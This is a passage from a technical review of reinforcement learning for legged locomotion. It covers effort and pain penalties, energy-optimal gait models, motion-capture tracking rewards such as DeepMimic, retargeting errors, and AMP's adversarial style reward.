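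When trained to run, the humanoid with constant torque limits hopped at every effort weight tested. The one with learned limits ran, with little difference between the muscle-based effort measure and plain torque. The realistic body thus prevented hopping, which changing the effort weight had not done. Torque limits, like locked joints, exclude some behaviours without lowering the reward for the rest.

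The runner bent its knees too little while its foot was on the ground. Jiang and colleagues cite biomechanics studies in which energy-minimising gaits had the same fault. One explanation is that people bend their knees more than the least-effort gait requires because the extra bend protects them against the unexpected.

### An effort weight that follows success

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained policies to control simulated muscles directly. They used four models of the human body, with between 18 and 90 muscles, and a reward with three parts:

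reward = speed − effort − pain.

The speed term is exp(−(v − 1.2)²) when the speed v is below 1.2 metres per second, a normal walking pace, and 1 at higher speeds. The effort term is mainly α Σ a³, the sum of the cubed muscle activities times a weight α. Two smaller parts penalise abrupt changes in the signals to the muscles and the number of muscles that are more than 15% active.

A value of α high enough to produce efficient walking late in training made learning collapse when Schumacher and colleagues applied it from the start. They suspect that the agent learns to keep its muscles almost inactive before it discovers that moving earns anything. So α starts at zero and changes after each training run according to a running average of the speed reward:

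- If the average has been above a threshold for some time, α goes up by a small step.
- If it has only recently risen above the threshold, α stays the same and the step shrinks by 10%.
- If it is below the threshold, α goes down by one step.

This rule searches for the largest effort weight α at which the agent can still walk. It treats walking as a constraint that the effort term must not violate, an approach that also works for weighting a style reward. α rose quickly with the simplest models, but with the most complex ones walking failed many times before the increases in α became small enough. The rule serves much the same purpose as the assisting forces of Yu and colleagues, but it changes the effort weight instead of the physics.

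Schumacher and colleagues compared the model's hip, knee and ankle angles with recordings of people. They measured the share of the gait cycle in which the model's average angle lies within one standard deviation of the human average. This measure is strict, since a natural movement that comes slightly early or late can score badly. They also took policies trained on flat ground and tested them on a course of ten one-metre tiles with slopes of up to 5 degrees.

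| Controller and body model | Muscles | Match to human data | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex controller, planar model (H0918) | 18 | 0.68 | 2.46 m |
| Learned policy, planar model (H0918) | 18 | 0.67 | 10.42 m |
| Learned policy, H1622 | 22 | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| Learned policy, H2190 | 90 | 0.50 | 10.59 m |
| Learned policy, MyoLeg | 80 | 0.43 | not tested |

The reflex controller in the first row uses fixed rules modelled on human reflexes, with settings that an optimiser adjusts. It matched people about as well as the learned policy on the same body, but covered less than a quarter of the distance on uneven ground. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the learned policy started from randomly varied poses and reflex controllers are sensitive to the starting pose. Models that matched people more closely didn't balance better. The model with the best match covered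 only about half as much ground as the 90-muscle model, which bent its knees too little.

### Leaning on the knees

The pain term is there because agents saved effort in a way that people avoid, by bending their knees backwards past straight. In the simulator, as in a real leg, soft tissue resists this movement, so an over-extended knee can hold up the body with very little muscle activity. The effort term penalises muscle activity but not the load on soft tissue, so it did not discourage agents from using this support.

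Such a gait would be painful for a person and might injure a joint, but the first two terms don't penalise pain or injury. Schumacher and colleagues therefore added a cost for torque against the joint limits and another for ground forces above 1.2 times body weight. Both costs are close to zero in a normal walk, so they rule out some ways of saving effort without otherwise shaping the gait.

The energy penalty of Fu and colleagues also reduced foot slip, but here the effort penalty encouraged a behaviour that broke an unstated constraint, and people had to notice the problem and add the constraint. The same thing happened with running, where agents hopped instead, crossing their legs and knocking them together, until Schumacher and colleagues added a penalty for such collisions.

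When they removed parts of the reward, the version with neither pain nor effort penalties matched human walking worst. A version with pain penalties but no effort penalty did better, which suggests that the pain penalties help. They report no version with effort penalties but no pain penalties, where one would expect the knees to over-extend, so the size of that problem is unclear.

The method also used human recordings, though no policy imitated them. Schumacher and colleagues chose the weights on the two smaller effort terms and the two pain terms by how closely the resulting gaits matched human data, then used the same four weights for every body. For the comparison with people, they selected the most human-like policy from ten training runs per body. Four weights and a choice of policy contain far less information than a recorded walk. Still, the scores in the table are not an independent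 test of whether effort and pain produce human walking, because the same measure guided these choices.

Running is closer to an independent test. In the expanded journal version, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (2025), Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues compared fast running with recordings and found larger differences than in walking, including too little bend in the knee. However, this comparison is weak evidence about the effort penalty, because they removed it for running at top speed.

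### Whether energy alone is enough

Schumacher and colleagues also tried a constant effort weight, an estimate of metabolic energy, and the cost of transport. Some of these produced low muscle activity but less human-like movement. The researchers conjecture that saving energy is too weak an incentive to produce a human gait when the learning method is as flexible as reinforcement learning.

Earlier work in biomechanics seems to contradict this. Srinivasan and Ruina (2006), in *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*, modelled a person as a point mass on two weightless legs that can change length. They searched for the pattern of leg force that covers a given distance with the least positive work. The best gait was a walk at low speeds, with the body swinging over a straight leg like an upside-down pendulum, and a bouncing run at high speeds.

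Simple formulas explain the change. Let V be the square root of the Froude number, which is v/√(gl) for a leg of length l, and let D be the length of a step divided by l. The work per unit of weight and distance is

walking: DU²/(8 − 2D²)

running: D/(8V²),

where U is the speed just before the leg pushes off, on the same scale as V. A walker must redirect the body from one arc to the next at each step, and the work this takes grows with the square of the speed. A runner who covers the same step faster spends less time in the air, falls less far and loses less energy on landing. When steps are short, U is close to V and D² is negligible, so the costs become DV²/8 and D/(8V²), which are equal at V = 1. People take longer steps and switch at a V of about 0.65, or roughly 1.9 metres per second for a 0.9-metre leg. That is close to where walking stops being optimal in the full model for steps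 of that length.

But Srinivasan and Ruina first had to rule out solutions that used less energy. With no limit on leg length, the best gait used enormous legs and resembled a rolling wheel with many spokes. With no fixed step length, it used tiny steps, because swinging a weightless leg takes no energy. With no fixed speed, the model could stand on one leg in the middle of a step forever. They also assumed that both legs behave identically, whereas Yu and colleagues needed a separate loss to produce this symmetry.

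Energy therefore selected human gaits only after people had excluded the alternatives it did not penalise. The pain term excludes such alternatives for a more detailed body. A real leg allows many more loopholes than a weightless one, and this may explain the difference between the two results better than the flexibility of the learning method does. The improvement that Jiang and colleagues got by restricting torques also supports this explanation. Search matters too. Srinivasan and Ruina's optimiser reached the same gait from many starting points, whereas training with a torque penalty missed the symmetrical walk, which takes less effort.

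Even the simple model doesn't match people exactly. Between walking and running, it predicts a third gait that people seldom use, in which the body swings over a straight leg and then briefly leaves the ground. *Inverted pendular running* reports that birds do use it. *The Cost of Leg Forces in Bipedal Locomotion* (Rebula and Kuo, 2015) adds that minimising work predicts much sharper forces on the ground than people produce. Their model produced smooth, human-like forces only when they also penalised how fast the force changes. Penalising the size of the force did not have this effect.

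### Bodies and humanoids without recordings since 2025

Recent work has made it easier for agents to learn to walk without recordings of human movement, but it is still unclear how human-like their walking will be. In *Bioinspired morphology and task curricula for learning locomotion in bipedal muscle-actuated systems*, Badie, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to balance, walk and run in the body of a four-year-old, then continued its training in an adult body. Agents that followed the same sequence of tasks but had an adult body from the start learned only to stand.

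Both the child's size and its proportions helped. A four-year-old's legs are light for its weight, so random muscle signals move them further and faster, and the agent therefore tries more movements. An adult body scaled down uniformly needed a longer schedule to succeed. The gaits broadly resembled human ones even though the reward had no carefully tuned terms for energy, pain or symmetry. But the knee again stayed too stiff early in each step, so effort can't be the whole reason for stiff knees. Badie and colleagues think a stiff leg makes balancing easier, and suggest adding a penalty on joint-limit torque like the one Schumacher and colleagues used.

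*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) cites work from 2025 that also uses assisting forces on humanoid robots, with a strength that adapts during training. *ECO* (2026) moves both energy and a reference motion out of the reward and treats them as constraints. This reduced energy use in simulation and on a real humanoid without making the walk less robust. Because *ECO* also uses a reference motion, the result isn't evidence that energy is enough as the only prior.

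In *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, Liu and Lau (2025) replaced human recordings with the movements of a simple simulated walker with a central mass and two springy legs. They trained this walker first, then rewarded a full humanoid for moving its feet and pelvis similarly. At 4 metres per second, the humanoid's average error relative to the simple walker was 44% lower than with training on speed alone.

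Liu and Lau call the simple walker's gait energy-efficient, but they trained the walker only to move forward, with no energy term in the reward. The improvement was also uneven, as the error in foot height fell by 62% on the right and 2% on the left. They measured the humanoid's similarity to the simple walker, not to people, and tested it only in simulation, where it could not move sideways or turn.

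*GaitSpan* (2026) develops a humanoid's running from its own walk and compares the result with two other approaches. Separate policies for each speed range, trained with an energy-based reward, used little energy but moved cautiously and spent little time in the air. A policy trained with a style reward from human recordings had a natural posture and coordinated its limbs well. But it used more energy at most speeds and spent a substantial part of each step in the air even at walking pace, when a human would keep at least one foot on the ground.

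*Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) describes a humanoid robot, designed partly for its appearance, for which reward terms were not enough. The robot learned from a standing pose and model-generated reference movements. Without the reference movements, it took rapid, inefficient steps and barely lifted its feet, and the remaining reward terms did not correct this. Without the standing pose, it nearly jumped when it started to walk.

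## Tracking recorded motion

A recording of a person walking contains the knee bend and arm swing that effort penalties failed to produce, so the most direct remedy is to reward an agent for copying the recording. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) did this for simulated characters three years before *AMP*. Its humanoid learned to walk, run, cartwheel and backflip from motion capture clips, most of them half a second to five seconds long, and each clip had its own policy.

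### A reward for staying close

The reward at each step is 0.7I + 0.3G, where G is the task reward (for walking in a given direction, say) and I measures how closely the character matches the pose that the clip has reached at that moment:

I = 0.65p + 0.1v + 0.15e + 0.1c.

Each of the four parts equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Part | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| p | joint angles, in radians | exp(−2 × sum of squared errors) |
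| v | joint speeds, in radians per second | exp(−0.1 × sum of squared errors) |
| e | positions of hands and feet, in metres | exp(−40 × sum of squared errors) |
| c | position of the centre of mass, in metres | exp(−10 × squared error) |

One foot 10 centimetres out of place cuts e to 0.67, while the same error in the centre of mass cuts c only to 0.90. The weights also determine when departing from the clip to do the task better increases the total reward. Raising the task reward G by 0.1 does so only if it lowers the imitation reward I by less than about 0.043.

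These exponentials flatten out with distance, whereas a squared-error penalty keeps growing. When a foot is 30 centimetres from its target, e has fallen to 0.03, and moving the foot further away barely lowers it further. A character far from the clip therefore gets little guidance on how to return, so the details of the training procedure are important.

### From a clip to a policy

Peng and colleagues took most of their clips from two public archives and used hand-made animation for a tyrannosaur and a dragon. Retargeting then converts the motion to the character's own body. For a simulated Atlas robot, nearly four times as heavy as their humanoid, they copied the joint rotations directly and trained a new policy.

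The policy also needs an input that indicates which part of the clip to copy. Peng and colleagues gave it a phase variable, a number that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and resets to 0 if the motion repeats.

Reference-state initialisation and early termination also keep training close to the clip. With reference-state initialisation, each run starts from the pose and velocity at a random point in the clip. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018) uses a backflip to explain why this helps. An agent learns the value of a state only by reaching it, and an untrained agent is very unlikely to complete a flip by accident. If some runs start in mid-air, the agent can learn that being upside down earns reward before it can get there by itself. Early termination, which Fu and colleagues also used, ends a run in this method when the torso or head touches the ground.

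Peng and colleagues removed each step in turn. The scores below are average returns, scaled so that 1 is the maximum.

| Skill | Both steps | Fixed start, early termination | Random start, no early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Spinkick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The character can learn to walk without either step. For the acrobatic skills, early termination raises the score more than the other step does. Without it, the character falls over and imitates the rest of the motion on the ground.

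The backflip score with a fixed start is misleading, because that character never flips. It makes a small backward hop and stays upright, yet earns 92% of the score of a character that does the whole flip. So a tracking reward can itself be underspecified. It averages over many joints and moments, and a policy can match most of them while missing the one thing that makes the motion a backflip. (Most of these figures come from a single training run, though Peng and colleagues say the behaviour was consistent across several.)

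### What a clip leaves out

A clip is a list of poses over time. It supplies posture, rhythm, smoothness and each joint's range of motion without a separate reward term for any of them, but it doesn't contain the purpose of the movement. When Peng and colleagues trained a character only to imitate a baseball pitch, its ball hit a randomly placed target in 5% of trials. A character trained only to imitate a spinning kick hit its target in 19%.

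| Task | Clip and task reward | Clip only | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Adding the clip to the task reward nearly doubled the success rate for the kick, so the prior also helped the agent find a solution. The clip lowered the success rate for the throw, because the character trained on the task reward alone ran up to the target with the ball in its hand. Running to the target succeeds more often than throwing, and the clip was needed to rule it out.

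The recording also shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed, and it seldom shows what the person would have done if something had got in the way. The running policy in *DeepMimic* withstood a 720-newton forward push lasting a fifth of a second, although training included no pushes. But the reward penalizes every departure from the clip, so it does not encourage the policy to give way.

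This matters when a robot works near people. *SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how firmly a standard tracking policy resists a force on the robot's hand. The stiffness was about 550 newtons per metre, so moving the hand 10 centimetres takes about 55 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5.6-kilogram object. The policy was exposed to such forces throughout training and learned to oppose them.

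To make the robot yield, Margolis and colleagues calculated in advance how the whole body should move when something pushes the hand, for many levels of force and stiffness. The policy still receives the original clip, but its reward depends on matching the adjusted motion, so it has to detect the push from its joints. In collisions it applied about half as much force as the standard tracker. It could also lift boxes of several widths using one clip of a person lifting a 20-centimetre box. It copied the clips less exactly when nothing was in the way, with an average joint error of 5.0 degrees instead of 2.0 for the lifting clip, though only 6.4 instead of 6.1 for walking.

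The recording did not determine how the robot should give way when pushed. With one setting in the advance calculation, the robot bent at the waist, and with another it squatted. People had to choose between the two, just as they had to add the pain term in the work on simulated muscles.

### Errors in the copy

Retargeting can introduce errors that were not in the performer's movement. Suppose a robot's legs are 0.8 times as long as the performer's, and the performer's pelvis travels 70 centimetres while one foot stays planted. With the same joint angles, the robot's legs can cover only 56 centimetres. If the retargeting shrinks the legs but not the path of the pelvis, the foot that should stay planted slides the other 14 centimetres in every step.

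The tracking reward is then higher if the robot copies the fault. A robot that slides its foot keeps the full score, whereas one that keeps its foot still would end the step 14 centimetres from the target, and its score would drop to 0.46 under the formula for e. Other faults, such as a foot below the floor, are physically impossible to copy, so the policy can only reach some compromise.

Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, measured the effect on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 0.8 times the size of an adult. They retargeted 21 clips with three methods, added a fourth set that Unitree had prepared, and trained a policy on each version without adjusting the reward. Fourteen of the clips worked well whichever method they used. The failures came from specific faults:

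- In one method's version of two long dances, parts of the body sank into the ground, by 60 centimetres in one case. In a test that imitated the real robot's software, these policies never reached the end of either dance, while those trained on the other versions always did.
- In another method's version of a stop-and-go run, the legs passed through each other, and the policy succeeded in 26% of trials.
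- Araújo and colleagues' own method made the waist jump suddenly in one dance, which cut success to 51%.

They suspect that earlier projects hid such faults by adding reward terms and adjusting them until the robot moved well. If so, some of the apparent benefit of recorded motion came from hand-written penalties. Klipfel, Sontakke and colleagues took a different approach in *Learning a Single Policy for Diverse Behaviors on a Quadrupedal Robot*, which retargeted 701 clips of a simulated wolf to a four-legged robot. They rewarded the position and orientation of the body and the positions of the feet, but not the joint angles, so that the policy did not have to reproduce a bad knee angle.

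The effect of small faults is less clear. *OmniTrack* (2026) reports that training on uncorrected motion went worse as the dataset grew, while training on physically consistent motion remained stable. But *PHUMA* (2025) compares six retargeting methods and finds that faithfulness to the original movement matters most. Once faithfulness was high, removing the remaining penetration and skating improved tracking little. Good tracking does not guarantee natural movement, however, since a policy that copies a sliding foot perfectly also tracks well. *ReActor* (2026) avoids some of these faults by retargeting inside a physics simulator, which prevents the robot's limbs from passing through its body.

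### Leaving the path

Even an agent that copies a clip perfectly is tied to one recorded motion. The phase variable in *DeepMimic* advances at a fixed rate, so a character that stumbles can't pause and resume. The designer must also pick a clip that suits the task, though the match doesn't always have to be exact. A character trained on a straight walk learned to turn along a winding beam. But when Atlas climbed stairs with a clip recorded on flat ground, its gait was awkward, and Peng and colleagues suspected that the clip was part of the cause.

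DeepMimic also gave the character several clips and scored it against whichever one it matched best. With five clips of walking and turning, the character switched between them as its target direction changed. With very different motions, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, it could learn only some of them.

Recent trackers use far more data. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained one policy for the G1 on 611 hours of retargeted motion. The policy completed more than 98% of clips from movement categories absent from training. It takes the next few poses as input instead of a phase variable, and those poses can come from any source. A second network, trained on the same recordings, turns a command for speed, direction and style into up to 2.4 seconds of new motion, which it can revise every tenth of a second. The designer no longer has to choose a clip, although the tracker still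 follows whatever motion it receives. The recordings also limit what that motion can be. Luo and colleagues removed stair climbing and sitting from the data because the robot could not perform them without stairs or a chair. They also note that they did not formally address safety or energy use.

Closer tracking doesn't always look better. *HoloMotion-1.5* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on over 10,000 hours of motion, with a reward still built from weighted exponentials of tracking errors. The policy completed 90.4% of 2,500 unfamiliar clips, slightly more than *SONIC*, with about half the error in joint angles. But it scored 39 out of 100 on an estimate of how people would rate the motion, while *SONIC* scored about 50, so average joint error evidently misses some of what people notice.

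### Removing the clip after training

*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings to train a policy that needs no reference motion once it is on the robot. The policy receives only the robot's own sensor readings and a command specifying forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The team trained versions for the G1 and two Atlas robots from about three hours of motion capture, in which a performer walked, ran, turned and sidestepped along planned routes.

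They first retargeted the recordings and corrected the timing. An object that falls 0.8 times as far takes √0.8 times as long, so for a robot at 0.8 scale they shortened each motion to 89% of its original duration. Speeds also fall to 89%, which leaves the Froude number unchanged. They then labelled every frame with the command the performer seemed to be following, which they estimated from the torso's movement.

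Training then has two stages. First, a "teacher" policy that receives the full target pose learns to track the recordings, using reference-state initialisation and early termination much as *DeepMimic* did. Then, in a step called distillation, a "student" policy that receives only the command and sensor readings controls the simulated robot and learns to match the action the teacher would have taken in each state. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the teacher and trained the student directly, its joint errors were 71% higher on three test motions, and on a sidestep it took a few steps and then stood almost still.

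The distilled student moves naturally but falls when it receives commands that are rare in the recordings, such as moving sideways while turning. In the second stage, half of the simulated robots therefore continue to earn reward for matching recordings, in short runs, while the other half follow random commands with no reward for matching any recording. All of them share one policy. The split between the two groups does the job of a weight on the prior:

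- With every robot following random commands, the policy soon developed a wobbling torso and unnatural arm swings.
- With every robot matching recordings, it fell when told to sidestep.
- With an even split, it did not fall in any of the tests of different commands, and kept much of the human style.

After an adjustment for small timing differences, the final policy's average joint error on the G1 was 0.055 radians (about 3 degrees) across eight motions from the dataset, compared with 0.033 for the teacher. Under the final policy, Atlas swung its arms, straightened its knees and rolled from heel to toe. A policy trained without recordings produced less of this coordination but followed commands about as accurately and reached high speeds sooner.

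Zhang and colleagues still use hand-written penalties for sliding feet, high torque and abrupt actions. The G1 also didn't learn from the recordings how to land on uneven ground. Its ankles were too stiff, and it stumbled whenever a foot met the floor at an unexpected angle. The researchers fixed this by adding bumps to the training terrain, as Fu and colleagues had done for their four-legged robot.

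The joint errors measure style only on motions in the training data. For commands the performer never carried out, there is no recording to compare with, and the evidence that the robot still moves naturally is the researchers' own judgement of its gait.

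## Learning a style reward with a discriminator

Tracking ties a character to a chosen clip. In *AMP*, Peng and colleagues instead trained a discriminator to tell recorded movement from the character's own, and rewarded the character for movement that the discriminator scored as recorded. The character can then use any part of a large set of clips in any order, without anyone having to label the clips or plan their sequence.

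The method is still widely used. *MimicKit* (Peng, 2025), an open-source toolkit, includes it, and other researchers have used the method to train humanoid robots to walk (*DAMP*, 2026) and to box (*RoboStriker*, 2026).

### From copying actions to matching behaviour

AMP builds on an imitation learning method that Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The simplest way to imitate an expert is to learn which action the expert took in each state. With few demonstrations this often fails, because a small mistake takes the agent to a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger mistakes. Another way is to infer a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and then train on it, but this usually means running reinforcement learning many times inside a search for the right reward.

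A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward and then training on it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. An agent can therefore match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without inferring a reward. It should not aim for an exact match, though, because a handful of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs, and an exact match would require the agent to avoid all of them.

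The discriminator makes a looser comparison. It estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), and the two networks take turns training. If the discriminator is always optimal, this reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. On a simulated humanoid, the agent matched the expert with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while copying the expert's actions directly never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

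Early attempts to apply the method to motion capture were less successful. According to Peng and colleagues, training was unstable and the movement looked much worse than that of a good tracking policy.

### Why the discriminator compares transitions

The experts in Ho and Ermon's tests were trained policies, so the data included every action. Motion capture records how a knee moved, but not the signal that moved it. Even a full record of a person's muscle activity would not translate into target positions for a robot's joints.

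Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, trained the discriminator on transitions, which are pairs of successive states. They reasoned that an imitator's actions need only have the same effect as the expert's. They also warn that matching single states can fail on cyclic tasks. For example, someone walking backwards passes through much the same poses as someone walking forwards, and only the order of the poses shows the direction.

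Switching to transitions loses some information, because several policies can produce the same transitions, while only one produces a given occupancy measure over states and actions. Unlike an effort penalty, the style reward therefore can't penalise effort that doesn't show in the movement, such as two opposing muscles pulling against each other.

Peng and colleagues gave the discriminator a short description of two frames, a thirtieth of a second apart:

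- the speed at which the pelvis moves and turns
- the rotation of each joint
- the speed of each joint
- the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis.

They measured everything relative to the pelvis and the direction it faces, so walking north and walking east count as the same movement. The description leaves out the target, the ball, the obstacles and the commanded speed, which lets one set of unlabelled clips serve many tasks. But it also means the discriminator cannot detect whether a movement suits the situation, so a leap gets the same score whether or not there is a gap to clear.

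### The loss and the reward

Peng and colleagues took their loss from image generation. Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, had argued that the usual logarithmic loss gives almost no correction to an artificial image that the discriminator already accepts, even if the image is still far from any real one. In AMP, the discriminator learns to output 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the character's own. Training minimises

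average of (D − 1)² over the recordings + average of (D + 1)² over the character's transitions.

The style reward is then

r = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²],

which equals 1 when D is 1 and 0 when D is −1 or lower.

It helps to work out what this rewards when the discriminator is ideal. Let p_data and p_policy be the probabilities of one transition in the recordings and in the character's movement. Its contribution to the loss is p_data(D − 1)² + p_policy(D + 1)², and setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

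D = (p_data − p_policy) / (p_data + p_policy).

With k = p_data/p_policy, the style reward becomes 1 − 1/(1 + k)², and the logarithmic reward of Ho and Ermon, applied to transitions, becomes log(1 + k).

| Transition | k | Ideal D | AMP reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times likelier in the data | 100 | 0.98 | 0.9999 | 4.62 |
| 10 times likelier in the data | 10 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 2.40 |
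| equally likely in both | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 10 times likelier in the policy | 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 100 times likelier in the policy | 0.01 | −0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The AMP reward mainly penalises movements that are not in the recordings. A character that moves exactly like the recordings receives 0.75 at every step. It can gain at most another 0.25 by favouring movements it has neglected, but it can lose the whole 0.75 by moving in ways the recordings don't contain.

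Because the reward never falls below zero, staying upright never lowers the character's total reward. The logarithm of k has no lower bound and is negative for nearly everything the character does early in training. In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that negative rewards can shorten runs, presumably because a character that falls early collects fewer of them.

The lower rows of the table also show that an ideal discriminator would give a policy early in training almost no indication of which clumsy movement was the least bad. A transition 100 times more likely under the policy than in the motion data gets a reward of 0.02, and one 1,000 times more likely gets 0.002. Real discriminators are smooth networks trained on limited samples, and they tend to give intermediate scores to near misses, which is partly why AMP can start learning.

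The choice of loss seems to matter less than the original argument for it suggests. *RoboStriker* and *ADP* (2026) keep the least-squares loss, while *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) presents AMP with an ordinary classification loss. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also used a classification loss. When they compared the logarithmic reward with a clipped linear one, they found only small differences in how accurately the character moved.

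### Which divergence the reward reduces

Peng and colleagues write that their objective minimises the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the recordings and the policy, citing a proof by Mao and colleagues. That proof doesn't cover the reward Peng and colleagues used.

Mao and colleagues use three numbers to describe their method: a is the label for artificial samples, b is the label for real ones, and c is the score the generator is trained to obtain. Their divergence proof requires b − a = 2 and b − c = 1. AMP's labels are a = −1 and b = 1, so c would have to be 0. But AMP's reward is highest at D = 1, so c is 1 and b − c is 0. Even when the conditions hold, the divergence in the proof is between p_data + p_policy and 2p_policy, rather than between p_data and p_policy.

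A different divergence does fit. Let t be p_policy/p_data, and hold the discriminator fixed at its ideal value. Shifting a little of the policy's probability onto a transition then costs (t/(1 + t))² in lost reward per unit of probability. This is the slope of the function

f(t) = t − 2 ln(1 + t) − 1/(1 + t).

The second derivative of f is 2t/(1 + t)³, which is never negative, so f is convex and its average over the recordings is smallest when the policy matches them. With an ideal discriminator, each update therefore pushes the character towards the recordings, as Peng and colleagues intended, but it reduces a different measure of mismatch from Pearson's.

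Choosing c to satisfy the proof would have made a poor reward. With c = 0, the reward would be something like 1 − D², which is highest for transitions that are equally common in the recordings and the policy's motion. A movement ten times likelier in the recordings would score 0.33, the same as one ten times likelier in the policy's motion, so the character would have no incentive to take up recorded movements it rarely performed. Mao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, got better images with c = 0 than with c = b on all four datasets. But an image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, whereas a policy receives only the score, so the result may not apply to policies.

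### The training loop

The discriminator and the policy train together from scratch. Each round goes as follows:

1. The character acts for 4,096 time steps, a little over two minutes of movement. Runs start at random moments in the clips and usually end early after a fall, as in *DeepMimic*.
2. The current discriminator scores every transition. The reward for the step is half the task reward plus half the style reward.
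3. The new transitions go into a replay buffer, which holds the latest 100,000.
4. The discriminator trains on batches of 256 recorded transitions and 256 from the buffer.
5. The policy trains on the new runs.

The buffer holds about 24 rounds of movement. Without it, the discriminator could overfit to the latest round, and the character could then return to an old fault without losing reward. Because of the buffer, p_policy in the formulas above is an average over recent versions of the policy.

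Peng and colleagues also added a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss, equal to 5 times the squared slope of D at the recorded transitions. Suppose the recordings show a knee bending to 60 degrees and the character bends its knee to 50. The discriminator learns to give higher outputs to larger bends, and its output may keep rising past 60. The character then bends its knee to 70, the discriminator's slope reverses, and the two can swing back and forth indefinitely. The penalty flattens D around the recorded transitions, so a character that has reached them gets no extra reward for going further.

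In the published ablations, removing this penalty had the worst effect, causing performance to fluctuate widely during training and leaving visible faults in the final movement. The ablations also cover the joint and body speeds in the discriminator's input, but not the least-squares loss or the replay buffer. Full training took 100 to 300 million time steps, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

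### How closely it copies one clip

To compare AMP with tracking, Peng and colleagues trained characters to imitate single clips, without a task reward. They adjusted for differences in timing, then measured the average distance between each joint's position and its recorded position, both relative to the pelvis.

| Motion | Tracking error (cm) | AMP error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.8 | 3.0 |
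| Run | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Cartwheel | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Roll | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Backflip | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| Sideflip | 19.1 | 12.4 |
| Front flip | 27.8 | 42.5 |

Tracking was more accurate than AMP on 18 of the 20 motions, including those of a dog and a tyrannosaur, and it generally learned faster. Peng and colleagues call the quality of the two methods comparable, which is fair for a walk but overstates AMP's quality on a backflip. AMP's advantage is that it can use many clips at once.

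### Gaits and sequences that nobody planned

To train a character to move in a given direction at a given speed, Peng and colleagues used 56 clips of eight actors walking, jogging and running, 434 seconds in total. The target speed varied between 1 and 5 metres per second. The character walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5. It also leaned into turns and slowed before sharp ones.

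Neither the task reward nor the style reward specifies a gait. Whatever the target speed, several recorded movements earn a good style score, and the task reward favours whichever of them matches that speed. A prior is meant to break ties left by the task reward, but here the task reward also chooses among movements the prior accepts.

In another task, the character had to walk up to a target and punch it. The dataset contained clips of walking and clips of punching, but none that combined them, and the character still learned to do one after the other. It could do this because the discriminator scores only one thirtieth of a second at a time, so nearly all the transitions in a walk followed by a punch are in the recorded clips, except for a few where the two movements join. The task reward also helped, because it was given first for approaching the target and then, within 1.4 metres, for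 moving the hand quickly towards it.

Doing two things at once is harder because none of the transitions appear in the motion clips. Peng and colleagues trained a character to walk while holding its hand at a given height, using separate clips of walking and waving. An ideal discriminator would score all of this movement near zero, so any success depends on how the network generalises. The character scored 0.89 out of 1 on both parts of the task, but it moved unnaturally when the hand target was high. When trained only on waving clips, it shuffled clumsily towards its goal.

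Peng and colleagues also tried putting the style into the controller instead of the reward. They first trained a low-level controller to track the clips, then trained a second policy to steer it using only the task reward. This method learned new tasks faster, not counting the 300 million time steps spent training the low-level controller. But the second policy could give the controller commands unlike any in its training, and the movement then became unnatural. With AMP, unnatural movement lowers the reward whenever it happens.

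### The recordings set the limits

Peng and colleagues repeated the speed task with different clips. The score in the last column is the average task reward, where 1 is the maximum.

| Recordings | Length (s) | Commanded speed (m/s) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 | 1 to 5 | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 230 | 1 to 5 | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204 | 1 to 5 | 0.63 |
| Stealthy walk | 137 | 1 | 0.89 |
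| Zombie walk | 18 | 1 | 0.94 |

A character trained only on walking clips walked whatever its target speed, and one trained only on running clips could not go slowly. The task reward is exp(−0.25 × squared speed error), so a character that always moved at 1 metre per second would average about 0.44, close to the walker's 0.46. A steady jog at 3 metres per second would average about 0.75. The walker could have raised its task reward by more than half by jogging, but the style reward presumably prevented this.

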